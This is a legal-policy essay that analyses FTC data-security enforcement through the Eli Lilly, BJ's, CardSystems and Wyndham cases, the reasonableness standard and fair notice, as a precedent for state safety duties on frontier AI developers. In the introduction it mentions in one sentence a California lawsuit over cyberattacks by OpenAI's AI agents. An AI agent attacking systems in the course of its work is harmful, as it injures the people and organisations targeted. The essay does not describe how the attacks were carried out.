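# FTC data-security enforcement as a precedent for frontier AI safeguard duties

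## Reasonableness duties and the FTC's powers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is the United States agency that enforces federal consumer-protection law and part of antitrust law. Congress has never given it a general data-security statute to enforce. Instead, from 2002 the agency used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce, to hold companies to a standard of reasonable security. Reasonable security is the level of data protection the law expects of a company given the risk, the cost and the measures available. The FTC built this standard case by case, mostly in settlements, and had to defend it in two major appeals, against the hotel group Wyndham and the medical laboratory LabMD.

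Similar wording now applies to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. California and New York define a frontier developer as one that has trained a foundation model (a large model adaptable to many tasks) with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those two states and Illinois have placed safety duties on such developers, some in very general terms, and each state's attorney general enforces them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by the company's AI agents. How much can we predict from the FTC's data-security record about what these duties will require and whether a court will enforce an order based on them?

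### Rules and open-textured duties

A legislature that wants companies to keep strangers out of their customer databases could require every password to have at least twelve characters, or it could require "reasonable access controls". The password requirement is a rule. An inspector can count the characters, and a company with ten-character passwords has broken the law even if no one ever got in. The requirement of reasonable access controls is an open-textured duty, meaning a legal duty stated in general words such as "reasonable" or "appropriate", whose content is settled only when someone applies it. Ten-character passwords may be enough for a florist's mailing list but may not be for a hospital, or for a firm whose login page allows a million guesses. A company with twenty-character passwords can still fail the duty if all its employees share one password and nobody changes it when people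 leave.

Legislators accept vague standards because of companies like that last one. A rule about password length covers only password length, and it becomes less useful as attacks change. A long password gives no protection when a thief tricks an employee into typing it on a fake page. Congress recognized the general problem when it created the FTC in 1914. The conference report on the bill warned that a Congress which tried to define every unfair practice "would undertake an endless task". As the FTC (1980) later explained in a letter to two senators, Congress therefore framed the ban in general terms and left the Commission to identify unfair practices, subject to court review, expecting the criteria to develop over time.

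Because the standard is so flexible, a company may find out what the duty required only after something has gone wrong. Becker (2020), in *When Congress Makes No Policy Choice*, quotes the FTC's account of reasonable security, which calls for measures that suit the sensitivity and volume of the data a company holds, the size and complexity of its business, and the cost of the tools that would reduce its vulnerabilities. A competent security manager would already weigh these factors, and she cannot tell from them whether last year's budget was enough. Becker argues that the FTC has left companies without adequate notice of what it expects. Wyndham raised the same complaint as a constitutional defence based on fair notice, the due-process requirement that a party could have known its conduct might break the law.

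### Deception and unfairness

Section 5 has two branches, and the FTC can use either against a company with poor security.

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. If an online shop tells customers it encrypts their card numbers but stores them as plain text, the FTC does not have to find a customer who was fooled, because likelihood is enough. It also presumes that an express claim like this one is material. Nor does it have to decide how much security an online shop ought to have, because the shop failed to meet the standard it set for itself.

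It is harder for the FTC to bring a deception claim against a company that promises nothing about security. Some omissions are deceptive, but silence about security is not automatically deceptive. The FTC needs its unfairness authority to act against such a company, because unfairness does not depend on what the company told anyone.

The unfairness test in 15 U.S.C. 45(n) has three parts. The practice must cause, or be likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers, consumers must not reasonably be able to avoid the injury themselves, and benefits to consumers or to competition must not outweigh the injury.

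An injury can be substantial without being large for any one person. In its 1980 letter, the FTC included small harms to large numbers of people and significant risks of concrete harm, but ruled out trivial or speculative harm and, in ordinary cases, emotional upset. J. Howard Beales, a former director of the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, gives the example of Orkin, a pest-control company that raised the annual fee on 207,000 lifetime contracts that had promised a fixed fee. Orkin took in more than $7.5 million, at about seven dollars a year per customer, and the FTC found the practice unfair. The FTC normally expects people to avoid injury by shopping around and to live with their choices, but it steps in where something obstructs the choice. Data security fits that description because shoppers cannot inspect a shop's servers before typing in a card number.

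The reasonableness standard in data-security law comes from weighing benefits against injury. A company that spends less on security can charge lower prices, and the FTC has to weigh that saving against the injury. It also counts the burdens a remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. A missing safeguard therefore counts against a company when it would have prevented a good deal of harm at modest expense, which is roughly what people mean by calling its absence unreasonable.

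The International Harvester case, which Beales recounts, shows how the FTC weighs costs and benefits more clearly than most cases about computers do. The company sold tractors whose fuel could, very rarely, spurt out and explode, and it did not tell buyers. Because the accident rate was below 0.001 percent, the Commission declined to call the silence deceptive. It still found the silence unfair, because the injuries were serious, a warning would have cost the company almost nothing, and buyers had no other way to learn about the danger. If the warning had been expensive enough, the Commission would not have found the silence unfair. Deception cases skip this weighing, according to Beales, because a material falsehood almost never has benefits worth counting.

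The unfairness test resulted from a political defeat, which the Eleventh Circuit recounts in *Labmd, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018). In 1964 the FTC had listed three factors: injury to consumers, offence to public policy, and immoral or unscrupulous conduct. In 1978 it relied on the second and third to try to ban all advertising directed to children. Congress responded by refusing to fund the FTC and shutting it down for several days. In the 1980 letter, the FTC dropped immorality as a separate ground, put consumer injury first, and set out the three-part test that Congress wrote into the statute in 1994. The FTC remained cautious, and according to Beales it almost entirely avoided unfairness claims during the 1990s, which probably helps to explain why its early data-security cases rested on companies' broken promises.

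### How the FTC brings a case

The FTC can specify what Section 5 requires by suing companies one at a time or by writing general rules. In data security, it has mostly sued individual companies.

The Commission can begin a case once it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law. In the administrative route (FTC, 2025), it issues a complaint, and an administrative law judge, an official within the agency, holds a hearing much like a trial. The losing side can appeal to the full Commission, the same body that brought the charges. If the Commission finds a violation, it issues a cease-and-desist order, which the company can ask a federal court of appeals to review. The Commission can instead go straight to a federal district court under Section 13(b) of the Act and seek an injunction, a court order to stop. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that heard LabMD's case,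 concluded that the choice should not affect the result, because the procedures are materially the same, the substantive law is the same, and the appeal goes to a court of appeals either way.

Most cases end before that point. A company that settles signs a consent agreement, accepting an order without admitting liability and waiving judicial review. The FTC publishes the proposed order for comment, normally for thirty days, and then decides whether to make it final. A final consent order binds the company much as a litigated order would. Becker counted seventy data-security cases between 1995 and early 2020 and reports that all but one ended with a consent order or with the FTC dropping the matter. Judges therefore had very little role in defining reasonable security as the standard developed.

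The FTC could also have set data-security requirements by rule. Section 18 of the FTC Act lets it issue rules that "define with specificity" which practices are unfair or deceptive. Such a rule could have replaced "reasonable access controls" with a requirement that companies can check in advance, perhaps even a twelve-character password. But Section 18 rulemaking is more demanding than the procedure most agencies use, which is to publish a proposal, take written comments and publish a final text. The FTC must first have reason to believe that the practice is "prevalent", and it must offer informal hearings at which interested parties have limited rights to cross-examine witnesses. Congress created this procedure in the Magnuson-Moss Act of 1975 and added to it in 1980, after the fight over children's advertising.

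*It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking* (Lubbers, 2016) compares how long the FTC took to make rules under the two procedures. Magnuson-Moss rules took almost six years on average, while rules made under ordinary procedure, such as those on children's online privacy, took less than one, according to *The FTC's Magnuson-Moss Rulemaking Process*, an article by the law firm Kelley Drye republished on Mondaq. The comparison is a little unfair, since Congress has usually told the FTC what to regulate in ordinary-procedure rules. Still, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, also concluded that the extra steps had caused delay and uncertainty, and thought they had probably contributed to courts overturning finished rules. Since six years is a long time in computer security, an agency that wanted to act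 on data breaches in the 2000s had good reason to bring cases instead.

### What a violation costs

Section 5 ordinarily carries no civil penalty (a fine payable to the government) for a first violation. The administrative process ends in an order to stop. If the company then violates the order, the FTC can seek a penalty in district court for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The maximum per violation was $41,484 when the Eleventh Circuit described the scheme in 2018, and it is adjusted for inflation. At that rate, a company that ignored one provision of its order for a hundred days would face up to about $4.1 million in penalties.

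Issuing an order before seeking penalties makes some sense, because the ban on unfairness is so general that an honest company can misjudge it. An order at least tells the company what to change before it risks a fine. But when the FTC seeks a penalty under an order, it has to prove that the company breached the order's own terms, so if the order is vague, the statute's vagueness is still unresolved when fines become possible.

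The FTC can get penalties without a prior order against the same company in a few situations. A company that breaks a Section 18 rule is liable if it knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that the rule prohibited its conduct. Some narrower statutes, such as the one on children's online privacy, give the FTC similar powers. The FTC can also seek penalties from a company that had actual knowledge of an earlier Commission decision condemning the same practice in a case against someone else. The FTC notes that this last power applies only to litigated decisions. Almost all the data-security cases settled, so few of them could become binding precedent backed by penalties.

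Penalties are separate from restitution and disgorgement, in which a company repays its customers or hands over its gains. For decades the FTC obtained both in a company's first case by suing under Section 13(b), because the courts of appeals read the power to grant a "permanent injunction" as including them. The U.S. Supreme Court ended that in *AMG Capital Management, LLC v. Federal Trade Commission* (2021). The FTC had accused Scott Tucker's payday-lending companies of deceiving borrowers, and a district court had ordered him to pay $1.27 billion. The justices reversed unanimously. They reasoned that an injunction stops ongoing or future conduct, while restitution addresses past conduct. They also pointed to Section 19 of the Act, which expressly allows the FTC to recover money for consumers, but on conditions that Congress would have had little reason to write if the FTC could avoid them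 by using Section 13(b).

To recover money for a first violation of Section 5, the FTC must now complete an administrative case, wait for the order to become final, and then bring a second suit under Section 19, as the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021) explains. In that suit, it must show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. Lying about the fees on a payday loan may well meet that standard, but being slow to install a security update probably does not, so the second suit seems nearly useless against ordinary carelessness with data. The *AMG* decision did not affect the FTC's power to seek penalties for breach of an order, including a consent order.

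### State consumer-protection law

The states work under different constraints because each has its own consumer-protection statute. Many of these statutes resemble Section 5 closely enough that lawyers call them "little FTC Acts". Their wording varies, but all reach deception in some form, and many also ban unfair practices. State attorneys general enforce them, usually in state court and often alongside the FTC over the same conduct. Congress preserved state-law remedies in Section 19, as the U.S. Supreme Court noted in the AMG case.

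Many of these statutes allow a civil penalty for a first violation. California's Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation. If a court treats each of 10,000 affected customers as a separate violation, the maximum total penalty is $25 million, and the attorney general can seek it without an earlier order.

The frontier AI laws follow the states' pattern here, not the FTC's. When a duty is loosely defined, a company may first learn what "reasonable" means from an enforcement action. If the FTC brings the action, the company normally pays no fine, only the cost of changing its practices, though it risks penalties if it fails to change them. A state attorney general's action may make it pay for conduct that no regulator had yet called unlawful, which gives it a stronger reason to argue that it never had fair notice.

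## The first data-security settlements: Eli Lilly, BJ's Wholesale Club and CardSystems

The FTC's first data-security cases rested on broken promises, but within a few years it was bringing cases against companies that had made no such promises. Its case against the drug company Eli Lilly relied on the company's statement to customers that it respected their privacy. The FTC charged BJ's Wholesale Club, a warehouse store chain, and CardSystems, a payment processor, only with having poor security. All three companies settled without admitting wrongdoing, and no court ruled on the cases, but other businesses still used the settlements as a guide to what counted as "reasonable" security.

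### Eli Lilly: a promise about privacy

Eli Lilly, which makes the antidepressant Prozac, launched an email service called Medi-messenger in March 2000 to remind people to take their medication. When Lilly closed the service in June 2001, an employee wrote a new program to notify subscribers by email, and the program put all 669 of their addresses in the "To:" line. Every subscriber could see who else had signed up for reminders at Prozac.com. One of them told the American Civil Liberties Union, and eight days after the email the ACLU (2001) asked the FTC to investigate.

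In its complaint, *In the Matter of Eli Lilly and Company* (2002), the FTC traced the mistake to Lilly's management. It alleged that Lilly had not trained its staff properly in privacy and security, and had given too little help and oversight to the employee, who had never written such a program. Nobody experienced had reviewed the program, and nobody had tested it internally before it went out to customers. Lilly had also broken some of its own written policies.

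The FTC charged all this as deception. Lilly said in its privacy policy that it respected visitors' privacy and had "security measures in place", including encryption. The FTC read this as a promise to take measures "appropriate under the circumstances", and alleged that Lilly had not taken them. But the word "appropriate" does not appear in the passages the FTC quoted, and the FTC did not allege that the encryption had failed. In a deception case the FTC can normally hold a company to the standard the company set for itself, but Lilly's promise was so vague that the FTC had to supply the standard.

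The FTC order barred Lilly from misrepresenting how well it protected customers' information and required an information security program. Lilly had to put suitable people in charge of the program and had to identify and address reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from poor training. Qualified people had to review the program in writing every year, and Lilly had to adjust it based on their findings. The order lasted twenty years, and each violation could cost $11,000 at the time.

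In testimony the next year, the FTC (2003) explained that Lilly's program resembled the one in the Safeguards Rule, a data-security rule for financial institutions under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. The FTC also described the order as containing "instructions" to companies, not just to Lilly.

Lilly paid no fine to the FTC. Several state attorneys general then reached their own settlement with Lilly over the same email. That settlement expanded on the federal order, according to InternetNews' *States Settle With Eli Lilly on Data Gaffe*. Lilly paid the states $160,000, according to *Eli Lilly Fined for Accidental Disclosure of Personal Information* (2002) in the legal newsletter E-TIPS.

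### BJ's: unfairness alone

BJ's ran about 150 membership stores in the eastern United States. Its staff tracked stock with wireless scanners, which connected to the same in-store computer network that carried customers' card details. In late 2003 banks began to discover purchases made with counterfeit copies of credit and debit cards whose real holders had all shopped at BJ's. The purchases came to several million dollars, and banks and their customers had to cancel and replace thousands of cards.

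The FTC set out five failures in *In the Matter of BJ's Wholesale Club, Inc* (2005):

- BJ's did not encrypt card information, either in transit or in storage.
- It kept the information in files that anyone could open with a commonly known default user name and password.
- It did not use readily available measures to limit access through its wireless network.
- It had no adequate means of detecting intruders or investigating security problems.
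- It stored card information for up to 30 days when it no longer had a business reason to, which also broke bank rules.

The FTC charged BJ's with unfairness alone and did not allege that the company had promised its customers anything. It applied the three-part test in a single sentence, asserting that the failures met all three parts. The FTC called the wireless safeguards "readily available" but did not estimate what any of the missing measures would have cost BJ's.

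The BJ's settlement also did not establish how the thieves got the card numbers. The FTC alleged only that a hacker "could have" reached them through the wireless network. According to *BJ's Wholesale Club Settles with FTC Over Customer Data*, in the trade magazine Progressive Grocer, the company maintained that there was no conclusive evidence of a breach. The FTC might have won anyway, since unfairness covers practices that are merely likely to cause injury, but BJ's could have seriously disputed its link to the fraud. The FTC reported that banks and other claimants were seeking about $13 million from the company as of May 2005. By settling, BJ's ended the federal case without admitting facts that those claimants would have wanted to prove.

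Shortly after the settlement became public, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *FTC Settles Another Case for Failure to Use Reasonable Security* (2005) that he was still trying to work out how BJ's practices differed from industry standards. If they didn't, he thought, the case had significant implications for everyone who handled credit cards, including restaurants and gas stations. BJ's had apparently broken one industry standard, the bank rules against keeping the data, which partly answers his question. The FTC gave no standard for comparison on the other four points.

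The FTC's order required BJ's to have a written security program "reasonably designed" to protect customers' information, with safeguards appropriate to the company's size and complexity, its activities and the sensitivity of the data. Like Lilly, BJ's had to put someone in charge, assess risks, control them and keep the program up to date. An outside professional also had to assess the program within 180 days and then every two years for twenty years, and certify that it worked well enough to give "reasonable assurance" of security. The FTC specified the assessor's qualifications in more detail than the technical safeguards. It named three professional certifications that would qualify someone to do the assessment, but did not mention encryption, default passwords or wireless access.

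### CardSystems: a known attack and a cheap defence

When a shopper pays by card, the shop asks the bank that issued the card to approve the purchase. CardSystems carried those requests for about 119,000 merchants. Since 1998 it had stored the banks' responses for up to 30 days, and its databases could hold several million at a time. The responses contained the data on a card's magnetic stripe, including the security code that shows a card is genuine.

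In September 2004 a hacker broke into CardSystems' network through SQL injection. In this kind of attack, someone types commands in SQL, a database query language, into an ordinary field on a web page, and a carelessly written application runs them. The hacker then installed programs on the network that, from November, sent out stolen card data every four days. By the time banks noticed the fraud in early 2005, the hacker had data from tens of millions of cards. The FTC called it the largest known compromise of financial data up to then.

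In *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc.* (2006), the FTC alleged six practices that, "taken together, failed to provide reasonable and appropriate security", and it again called the result unfair. It said that CardSystems had stored the data in a vulnerable format, had not adequately checked its systems for well-known attacks such as SQL injection, and lacked "simple, low-cost, and readily available defenses" against them. CardSystems had also failed to use strong passwords, limit access between its computers and the internet, and watch for intruders.

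The charge against CardSystems is stronger than the one against BJ's because the FTC could describe the attack. It identified the weakness, alleged that the defence was cheap, and connected both to the stolen data. This is close to how the FTC weighed costs against injury in the tractor case, where a warning would have cost the manufacturer almost nothing. However, the FTC did not say how much CardSystems' defence would have cost.

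CardSystems had stopped doing business before the settlement. Pay By Touch had bought its assets in December 2005 and kept serving the same merchants with the same equipment and former CardSystems employees, so the FTC bound both companies. According to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2006), they had to run a security program like the one required of BJ's and obtain an outside assessment every two years. Neither paid a fine to the FTC, because the agency could not seek one for a first violation of Section 5. InternetNews' *CardSystems Settles Data Breach Charges* contrasts them with the data broker ChoicePoint, which paid $10 million in a similar case under a different statute.

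### How a settlement became guidance

The FTC relied on others, rather than its own inspections, to discover these problems. The ACLU brought it the Lilly email, and banks uncovered the card fraud in the other two cases. FTC staff then investigated and drafted a complaint, which the company saw before signing a settlement. The FTC published these documents for comment, with a plain summary of the charges and terms. It made the Lilly order final about ten months after the ACLU's letter, while the BJ's order came nearly two years after banks began noticing the counterfeit cards.

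In March 2002, two months before the Lilly order became final, Laflamme, Humphreys and Kupin (2002), three lawyers at the firm Akin Gump, wrote in *The Lesson from Eli Lilly's Privacy Woes* that it gave "great insight into what the FTC expects". They advised companies to train and supervise employees and to make someone responsible for customers' information. After CardSystems, another law firm, Duane Morris, warned that the Commission had "little tolerance" for companies that failed to protect financial data.

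The FTC encouraged this reading. Commissioner Orson Swindle said Lilly's response could be "a model for others to follow". The trade newsletter Health Information Compliance Alert reported that the agency's chief wanted other companies to consult the settlement when writing their privacy policies. Yet the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2002), which accompanied the Lilly papers, ends with a disclaimer that it is not an official interpretation of the order. The FTC repeated the disclaimer in the CardSystems case.

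Because no judge had written an opinion, lawyers had to supply the reasoning themselves, and cautious lawyers tend to ask for more than the regulator did. Laflamme and her colleagues, for example, told companies to establish "foolproof procedures" for personal information. No security procedure is foolproof, and the FTC had asked Lilly only for measures appropriate under the circumstances.

A company could learn different things from a complaint and from an order. A retailer that read the BJ's complaint in 2005 would have known to change default passwords, encrypt card data, secure its wireless network and delete old records. But the complaint contained only unproven allegations and imposed no duties on anyone. The order bound only BJ's and contained few specific technical steps. It required the company to appoint someone to run a security program, identify and address risks, test the results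 and bring in an outsider to check the work.

The consent order required BJ's to maintain reasonable security but left out the details, which appeared only in the FTC's non-binding complaint. BJ's might have complied without encrypting anything, if its program was reasonable as a whole and the assessor certified it. If the FTC disagreed, the two sides would have had to argue about reasonableness again, this time with penalties at stake. The Eleventh Circuit refused to uphold an order of this kind in LabMD's case.

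### What recurs in forty-seven cases

Wright and Hamin (2024) looked beyond these three cases in *"Reasonable" Cybersecurity in Forty-Seven Cases*, a study of the FTC's record from 2002 to 2024 for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank. From 306 consumer-protection cases that the agency had tagged "privacy and security", they selected the 47 that rested on Section 5 alone and involved either a weakness in an information system or a break-in by an outsider. Lilly is not on their list, presumably because an employee's mistake caused the disclosure, so the earliest order they examined is one against Microsoft from December 2002.

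The analysis of what the FTC considered unreasonable excludes three more cases, in which a company had made a false claim about one specific practice. All 44 remaining complaints use the word "reasonable" about security. The table gives the counts for the main failures and shows which failures the FTC had alleged against Eli Lilly, BJ's and CardSystems.

| Failure alleged | Complaints, of 44 | Early cases |
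|---|---|---|
| Storing data unencrypted | 20 | BJ's |
| Leaving commonly known weaknesses open | 17 | CardSystems |
| Poor monitoring or control of network access | 14 | BJ's, CardSystems |
| Inadequate staff training | 12 | Lilly |
| Too little testing or auditing | 11 | Lilly, CardSystems |
| Weak or easily guessed passwords | 10 | BJ's, CardSystems |
| Keeping data without needing it | 10 | BJ's, CardSystems |
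| Missing or inadequate written security program | 10 | None |
| Poor oversight of service providers | 8 | None |
| Slow installation of security updates | 5 | None |
| No multifactor authentication | 3 | None |

The counts are approximate. For example, Wright and Hamin left BJ's out of the twenty companies that stored data unencrypted, although the FTC alleged that it did. Still, the counts show that most of the common failures had appeared by 2006 and that some hardly changed afterwards. The FTC faulted companies for SQL injection weaknesses in nine cases, the latest in 2023. Multifactor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone, appears in the cases only from 2022.

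Wright and Hamin found that the FTC argued in three main ways that a failure was unreasonable. It often argued that the company should have foreseen the danger. In its complaint against the clothing company Guess, the FTC pointed out that experts had been warning about attacks on web applications since at least 1997. It also pointed to the low cost and availability of a fix, as it had with CardSystems. The camera maker TRENDnet, for instance, had left login details unencrypted although free software to protect them had been available since 2008. Sometimes the FTC cited its own earlier cases. When it charged the alcohol-delivery company Drizly in 2022, it noted that it had publicized several of the same failures in its 2018 complaint against Uber.

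The FTC also changed its mind about a security practice at least once. Between 2008 and 2011 it faulted four companies for not making people change their passwords regularly. By 2016 there was evidence that regular changes did little for security, and the FTC suggested in a post that organizations rethink them. No later complaint mentions the practice. This reversal is the best argument for keeping the orders general. If the FTC had written regular password changes into a twenty-year order in 2008, the company would have had to keep requiring them until 2028.

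Wright and Hamin could study only companies that the FTC charged, because the FTC does not publish a complaint when its staff examines a company's security and finds it good enough. This limits how well the cases can serve as a standard. The 44 complaints show what fell short, but a reader has to guess how much would have been sufficient. The sample is also small, at about two cases a year across every industry that holds consumer data.

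### Are the settlements law?

Judges make common law by deciding disputes and giving reasons that later judges follow. In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argue that the FTC's privacy settlements are "functionally equivalent to a body of common law". They concede that there are hardly any court decisions. Their evidence is that companies and their lawyers study the settlements closely and adjust their practices accordingly, and that the FTC's standards have grown so specific that they resemble rules. They use this to answer the charge that the agency acts arbitrarily and gives companies little guidance.

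The three cases support the point about lawyers, who were drawing lessons from Lilly before the order was final. The complaints became more specific, moving from poor training at Lilly to a named attack with an inexpensive defence at CardSystems. The orders became more demanding, with outside assessors and professional certifications, but they were no clearer about which safeguards a company needed.

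The cases are also somewhat consistent, as one would expect of a common law. The FTC said publicly that CardSystems resembled its cases against BJ's and the shoe retailer DSW. Anyone who had read the BJ's complaint could have predicted about four of the six failures the FTC alleged against CardSystems.

CardSystems couldn't have learned from the BJ's settlement, because the hacker broke in nine months before the FTC announced it. BJ's had even less warning. Its failures dated from the winter of 2003–04, and until then every FTC case on the Atlantic Council's list had alleged deception. CardSystems did have one relevant warning in the 2003 Guess complaint, which covered SQL injection. Later companies had more warning, and a court cited the CardSystems complaint when it held that Wyndham had fair notice. The first defendant in any new line of common-law cases also lacks earlier cases to follow,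 and BJ's at least paid the FTC no fine.

The law professor Gus Hurwitz, and Geoffrey Manne and Ben Sperry of the International Center for Law and Economics, reject the comparison with common law. They argue that settlements produce no reasoned precedent and lack adversarial testing, in which each side attacks the other's evidence and arguments. The lack of testing probably matters least in CardSystems, where the FTC could trace the theft step by step. In Lilly, nobody seems to have disputed the facts, but a judge might have asked whether saying that a company "respects" privacy amounts to promising appropriate staff training. The critics are most clearly right about BJ's. The FTC had no proven intrusion, the company denied that there was conclusive evidence of one, and a trial would have forced somebody to decide whether bad security plus fraud elsewhere was enough.

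Their point about reasons holds for all three cases. When the FTC alleges that six practices "taken together" were unreasonable, a company with four of them cannot tell whether it is breaking the law, because it doesn't know whether one failure was decisive or whether the FTC would have sued over weak passwords alone. Juries don't explain negligence verdicts either, but in ordinary litigation appeal judges write opinions that gradually establish which facts matter. Solove and Hartzog are right that companies treat the settlements as law, but lawyers still have to guess which failures mattered and may recommend foolproof procedures as a result.

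Becker objects that Congress never made the policy choice that the FTC has been enforcing. This objection is weak against the deception charge in Lilly, because Congress banned deception directly. It is also not very strong against the unfairness charges in BJ's and CardSystems, because the unfairness test is in the statute too, and millions of dollars in card fraud is a plain example of substantial injury, regardless of how strong the proof was in BJ's.

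The orders are harder to defend against him. Congress had legislated on data security for financial institutions, and the FTC had written a program for them under that law. The FTC then applied a program much like it to Eli Lilly, a drug company, and a similar one, with outside assessors added, to BJ's, a chain of warehouse stores. Congress had not chosen that program for either business. Both companies agreed to it, so neither asked a court whether the FTC could have imposed it.

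## FTC v. Wyndham: did the company have fair notice?

Unlike Eli Lilly and BJ's, Wyndham challenged in court the FTC's power to treat poor data security as an unfair practice. The hotel group also argued that, even if the FTC had this power, it had never told companies what security the law required. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015), three judges of the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, rejected both arguments.

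The judges ruled at an early stage, on Wyndham's motion to dismiss. A court deciding such a motion takes the plaintiff's factual allegations as true and asks whether they would amount to a violation. The judges therefore decided only that the FTC could continue trying to prove its case. They did not find that Wyndham's security was unfair, or even that it was as poor as the FTC claimed.

### Three break-ins

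Wyndham licensed its name to about 90 independently owned hotels. Each hotel had a property management system, which held guests' names, addresses and card details. Wyndham managed these systems, told the hotels how to configure them, and connected them to its own network in Phoenix, Arizona.

According to the FTC, hackers first got in through a Phoenix hotel in April 2008. They guessed user names and passwords until they reached an administrator account on Wyndham's network, then took unencrypted data on more than 500,000 accounts and sent it to a domain in Russia. In March 2009 hackers got in through an administrator account again and took card data on about 50,000 people from 39 hotels. Wyndham noticed only two months later, when customers complained about fraudulent charges. It then found that computers at more than 30 hotels had malicious software from the first attack. In late 2009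 hackers took the card data of about 69,000 more customers from 28 hotels, and this time Wyndham learned of it from a credit card company.

The FTC put the total at over 619,000 consumers and at least $10.6 million in fraud. It alleged seven kinds of failure:

- Wyndham let hotels store card details as readable text.
- It allowed easily guessed passwords. At one hotel the user name and password for a system made by Micros Systems were both "micros".
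- It did not use firewalls, which filter network traffic, or other readily available measures to separate the hotels' systems, its own network and the internet.
- It let hotels connect to its network without proper precautions. One used an operating system that had gone more than three years without a security update.
- It did not adequately restrict outside vendors' access.
- It did not take reasonable measures to detect intruders or investigate security problems.
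- It did not respond properly to incidents, and failed to check its network for software that hackers had used before.

The FTC sued Wyndham in June 2012. Besides unfairness, it charged the company with deception over its privacy policy, which promised "industry standard practices", encryption and firewalls. In April 2014, Esther Salas, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss either claim. She let Wyndham appeal immediately on unfairness, and the Third Circuit agreed to decide whether the FTC had authority over data security and whether Wyndham had fair notice. The appeal did not cover the deception claim.

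### The FTC's authority over data security

Wyndham argued that the statute's three-part unfairness test was only a minimum, and that the ordinary meaning of "unfair" added further requirements, such as unscrupulous conduct. The judges accepted that the three parts might not be the whole test. But they found that the Supreme Court had already rejected the idea that conduct must be unscrupulous to be unfair, and that the other requirements Wyndham proposed were either unpersuasive or met by the facts the FTC alleged.

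Wyndham also argued that a business cannot be unfair to its customers when criminals have victimized the business itself. The judges could think of no authority for this. A company can be liable for foreseeable harm inflicted by criminals, and Wyndham did not claim that the break-ins were unforeseeable. The company also warned that the FTC would next sue supermarkets for leaving banana peels on the floor. The judges replied that a supermarket should hardly be immune if 619,000 customers had slipped on its peels.

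Wyndham's argument from later legislation was more serious. Congress had passed narrower laws on the data of credit bureaus, financial institutions and children's websites, and Wyndham said Congress would have had no reason to pass them if the FTC already had general authority. The judges answered that those laws required the FTC to write rules, whereas Section 5 only allowed it to act, and that some freed the agency from the usual need to prove substantial injury or from the slow Magnuson-Moss procedure.

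The appeals court left the question of injury largely open. Wyndham had argued in the trial court that customers lost nothing because banks refund fraudulent charges. Solove (2015) lists this among the arguments that the appeals court rejected. The appeals court said that likely injury can be enough, but it declined to consider whether the FTC had properly pleaded its unfairness claim, because Wyndham had not asked to appeal that point.

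### How much notice the law requires

The Constitution's Due Process Clause bars the government from punishing people under a law that gives an ordinary person no fair warning of what it forbids. Courts require the clearest warning in criminal cases and much less from civil laws that regulate business, because companies have reason to plan ahead and can look up the law. Such a civil law violates the clause only if it is "so vague as to be no rule or standard at all".

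Wyndham argued for a stricter test, claiming a right to know with "ascertainable certainty" which security practices the FTC required. The Third Circuit agreed that courts sometimes use this test, and explained that the choice of test depends on who has final authority to interpret the law.

Sometimes an agency administers a statute but has no special authority to create new rights or obligations under it. A court then decides for itself what the statute means, giving the agency's view as much weight as its reasoning deserves, and a company is entitled only to the ordinary notice that a civil statute provides.

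Congress may instead leave a gap in a statute for the agency to fill. Under the Supreme Court's 1984 *Chevron* decision, which still applied in 2015, courts had to accept any reasonable reading the agency adopted, even if they preferred another. Companies could then insist on ascertainable certainty. They could also do so when an agency interpreted its own regulation, since courts usually deferred to that interpretation too.

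Suppose a statute requires hotels to fit "adequate locks". A lawyer might conclude that a judge would accept a sturdy deadbolt, and the hotel can probably rely on that if a judge decides what the statute means. If an agency decides, it could insist on electronic locks that record every entry, provided that this was also a reasonable reading, and a new administration could change the requirement again. The lawyer cannot work out from the statute which reading the agency will choose, so the agency has to make its choice clear before it punishes anyone.

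### Why Wyndham lost the stricter test

Wyndham could claim the ascertainable certainty standard only if there was an FTC interpretation that the court had to accept, and it had spent much of the case denying that there was one. In January 2014 the Commission had refused to dismiss its administrative case against LabMD, holding that Section 5 covered data security. If the judges deferred to that decision, Wyndham would probably lose on the FTC's authority, so the company argued, among other things, that the FTC had adopted the position to win lawsuits, that the FTC had misread the statute, and that the decision was not final.

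Wyndham argued seven times, by the judges' count, that no FTC rule, decision or document deserved deference. At oral argument, its lawyer said that this included the consent decrees and a 2007 FTC brochure, and agreed that the FTC was asking the court to decide for itself whether poor data security was unfair. The judges accepted this position. They reasoned that if they owed the FTC no deference, they were interpreting an ordinary civil statute, and Wyndham was entitled only to notice of what the statute meant.

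Wyndham could have argued that the court owed the FTC no deference but that, if the court did defer, the FTC had to give the company ascertainable certainty. The judges said a court could still reconsider how much notice Wyndham should have had if the case later came to depend on deferring to an FTC interpretation.

The Third Circuit's reasoning makes sense for a company that goes to court, but hardly any did. A company that settles never finds out how a judge would read Section 5. It has to satisfy the FTC, which decides whether to sue and which terms to accept based on its own view of reasonable security. In practice, the FTC's interpretation decided the outcome for almost every company before Wyndham, yet the FTC did not have to give the clear warning that the Third Circuit expects when an agency's interpretation is legally controlling.

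### What gave Wyndham notice

Under the remaining test, Wyndham had fair notice if it could "reasonably foresee that a court could construe its conduct as falling within" the statute. The FTC can meet this test easily because the second "could" means a company need only be able to foresee that it might lose, not that it would.

The judges first described the unfairness test as a cost-benefit analysis that considers how likely consumers are to suffer harm at a given level of security, how large the harm would be, and what stronger security would cost consumers. They called the test "far from precise" and accepted that some companies would be unable to tell whether they met it, but said that due process does not entitle a company to a law without close calls.

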